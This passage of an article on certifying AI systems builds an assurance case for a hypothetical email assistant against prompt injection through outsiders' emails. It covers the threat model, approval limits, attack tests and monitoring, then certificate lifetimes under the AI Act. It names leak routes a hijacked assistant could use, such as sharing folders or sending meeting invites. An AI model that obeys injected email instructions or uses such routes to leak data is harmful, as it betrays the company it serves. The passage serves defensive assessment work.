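This approach suits a maker who controls the model, but it works less well for the email assistant, because the company that rents the model can't say in advance how the supplier will change it. A change plan also covers only the maker's own changes, and a device can become less secure without changing if someone invents a better attack.

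### An assurance case for the email assistant

No certificate yet covers the email assistant's main risk, but its operator can still write an assurance case, which sets out the evidence in a form that an outsider can check. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a security claim to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. Safety engineers have long written similar arguments for nuclear plants and oil rigs. All the numbers in the email assistant's assurance case are invented.

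| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No email from an outsider can make the assistant send information outside the company unless an employee has read and approved the message | The parts below |
| Threat model | The attacker can send any number of emails, knows the design and practises on his own subscription. He has no staff account and can't alter the supplier's model | A dated threat analysis |
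| Permission limits | The mail server holds every outgoing message until an employee approves it. The assistant can't open web addresses or change its own settings | Server settings, and tests in which testers write the assistant's commands themselves |
| Attack tests | No unapproved message left the company in 200 adaptive attempts on each of 50 tasks | Logs, the testers' access, and results with the defences off |
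| Monitoring | A decoy password and unfamiliar addresses set off alarms, and someone can cut the assistant's access within 15 minutes | A timed drill |
| Assumptions | Employees read what they approve, no other program sends the assistant's drafts, and the supplier announces model changes | Spot checks and the supply contract |

An assessor should attack the permission limits first, because the claim depends mostly on them. If they hold, a fooled model can't send anything by itself, so the claim is still supported even if the attack tests were poor. If the limits fail, the claim depends on those tests, and even when no attack succeeds on 50 test tasks, an attacker could still succeed on as many as 5.8% of similar tasks.

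Without having to fool the model first, an assessor can assume that an attacker already controls it, issue commands in its place, and see whether any data gets out. Even if the mail server holds every message, the assistant may still be able to share a folder with an outsider or invite one to a meeting with a contract in the description. The test takes perhaps a day and, unlike an attack on a language model, usually gives the same result when repeated.

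The next weak point is the assumption that employees read what they approve. An assessor could slip a few harmless but obviously wrong drafts into the normal queue and count how many go out. If employees miss one bad draft in 20, and each miss is independent, an attacker who gets 20 drafts in front of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. In that case the company should require approval less often but make each review more thorough, perhaps by requiring it only when a message has an attachment or goes to a new address. It would then have to rewrite the claim, since some messages would go out unread.

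The case should also list what would void it. One unapproved message to an outsider would disprove the claim. A new add-on or permission that gives the assistant another way to send data should void the case immediately, even if no attack has occurred, because the argument depends on data having only one way out. A new model from the supplier would void the attack tests but not the permission limits, so the company could keep the assistant running while testers repeated the tests.

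People may write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, published in 2009, found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers they should have caught, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Paying the assessor for finding a faulty step in the argument, rather than for signing the case, would reduce that temptation.

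### Certificates for models that change every month

Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years. A supplier that changes its model every month would release 48 versions in that time. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If every new model counted as a substantial modification and each assessment took three weeks, the system would be under assessment for about three weeks of every month.

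A certificate can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. When Gray Swan's benchmark changed, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, so a certifier that required less than 3% would have passed the same model in July and failed it in September.

Certifiers could certify the provider's procedures, as with EN 18286, so that the certificate stays valid when the model changes. But such a certificate doesn't show how the product performed when someone attacked it. Certifying each version gives much better information, but that information goes out of date much sooner.

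It would be better to certify different parts of a system for different periods. A certificate that an AI assistant can't send mail without approval could last until someone changes the assistant's permissions. A certificate about how often attackers fool the model should expire when the model changes, or after perhaps three months if it doesn't. When the model changes, the operator could rerun saved attacks the same day and bring in specialists only if the results got worse or the next quarterly test was due. Saved attacks will miss new weaknesses, but the permission limits would contain much of the damage until specialists next test the model.

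Independent testers can reliably confirm that a specific version and configuration of a system resisted a stated number of attacks by people with a stated level of access. They can also check that the documents match the product and that the permission limits work. Because they don't lose a sale if the product fails the test, they have less reason than the vendor to define success generously.

Outside testers can't vouch for how the next version will perform, or how the system will hold up against attacks that nobody has invented yet or after a customer switches off the approval step. They usually can't say how likely a breach is either. They are also less independent if the provider chooses and pays them, though common rules on attempts and access would leave less room for leniency.

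Europe may also be short of competent assessors. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so bodies that want to continue will need designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus also provides for codes that show which types of AI technology each body is competent to assess. Providers should check these codes, because a laboratory that has tested lifts for 20 years may have no experience of attacking neural networks.

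A buyer needs no expertise to check whether the version named on the certificate is the version in use. If the supplier won't say which model is running, the buyer can't know whether the certificate applies to it.
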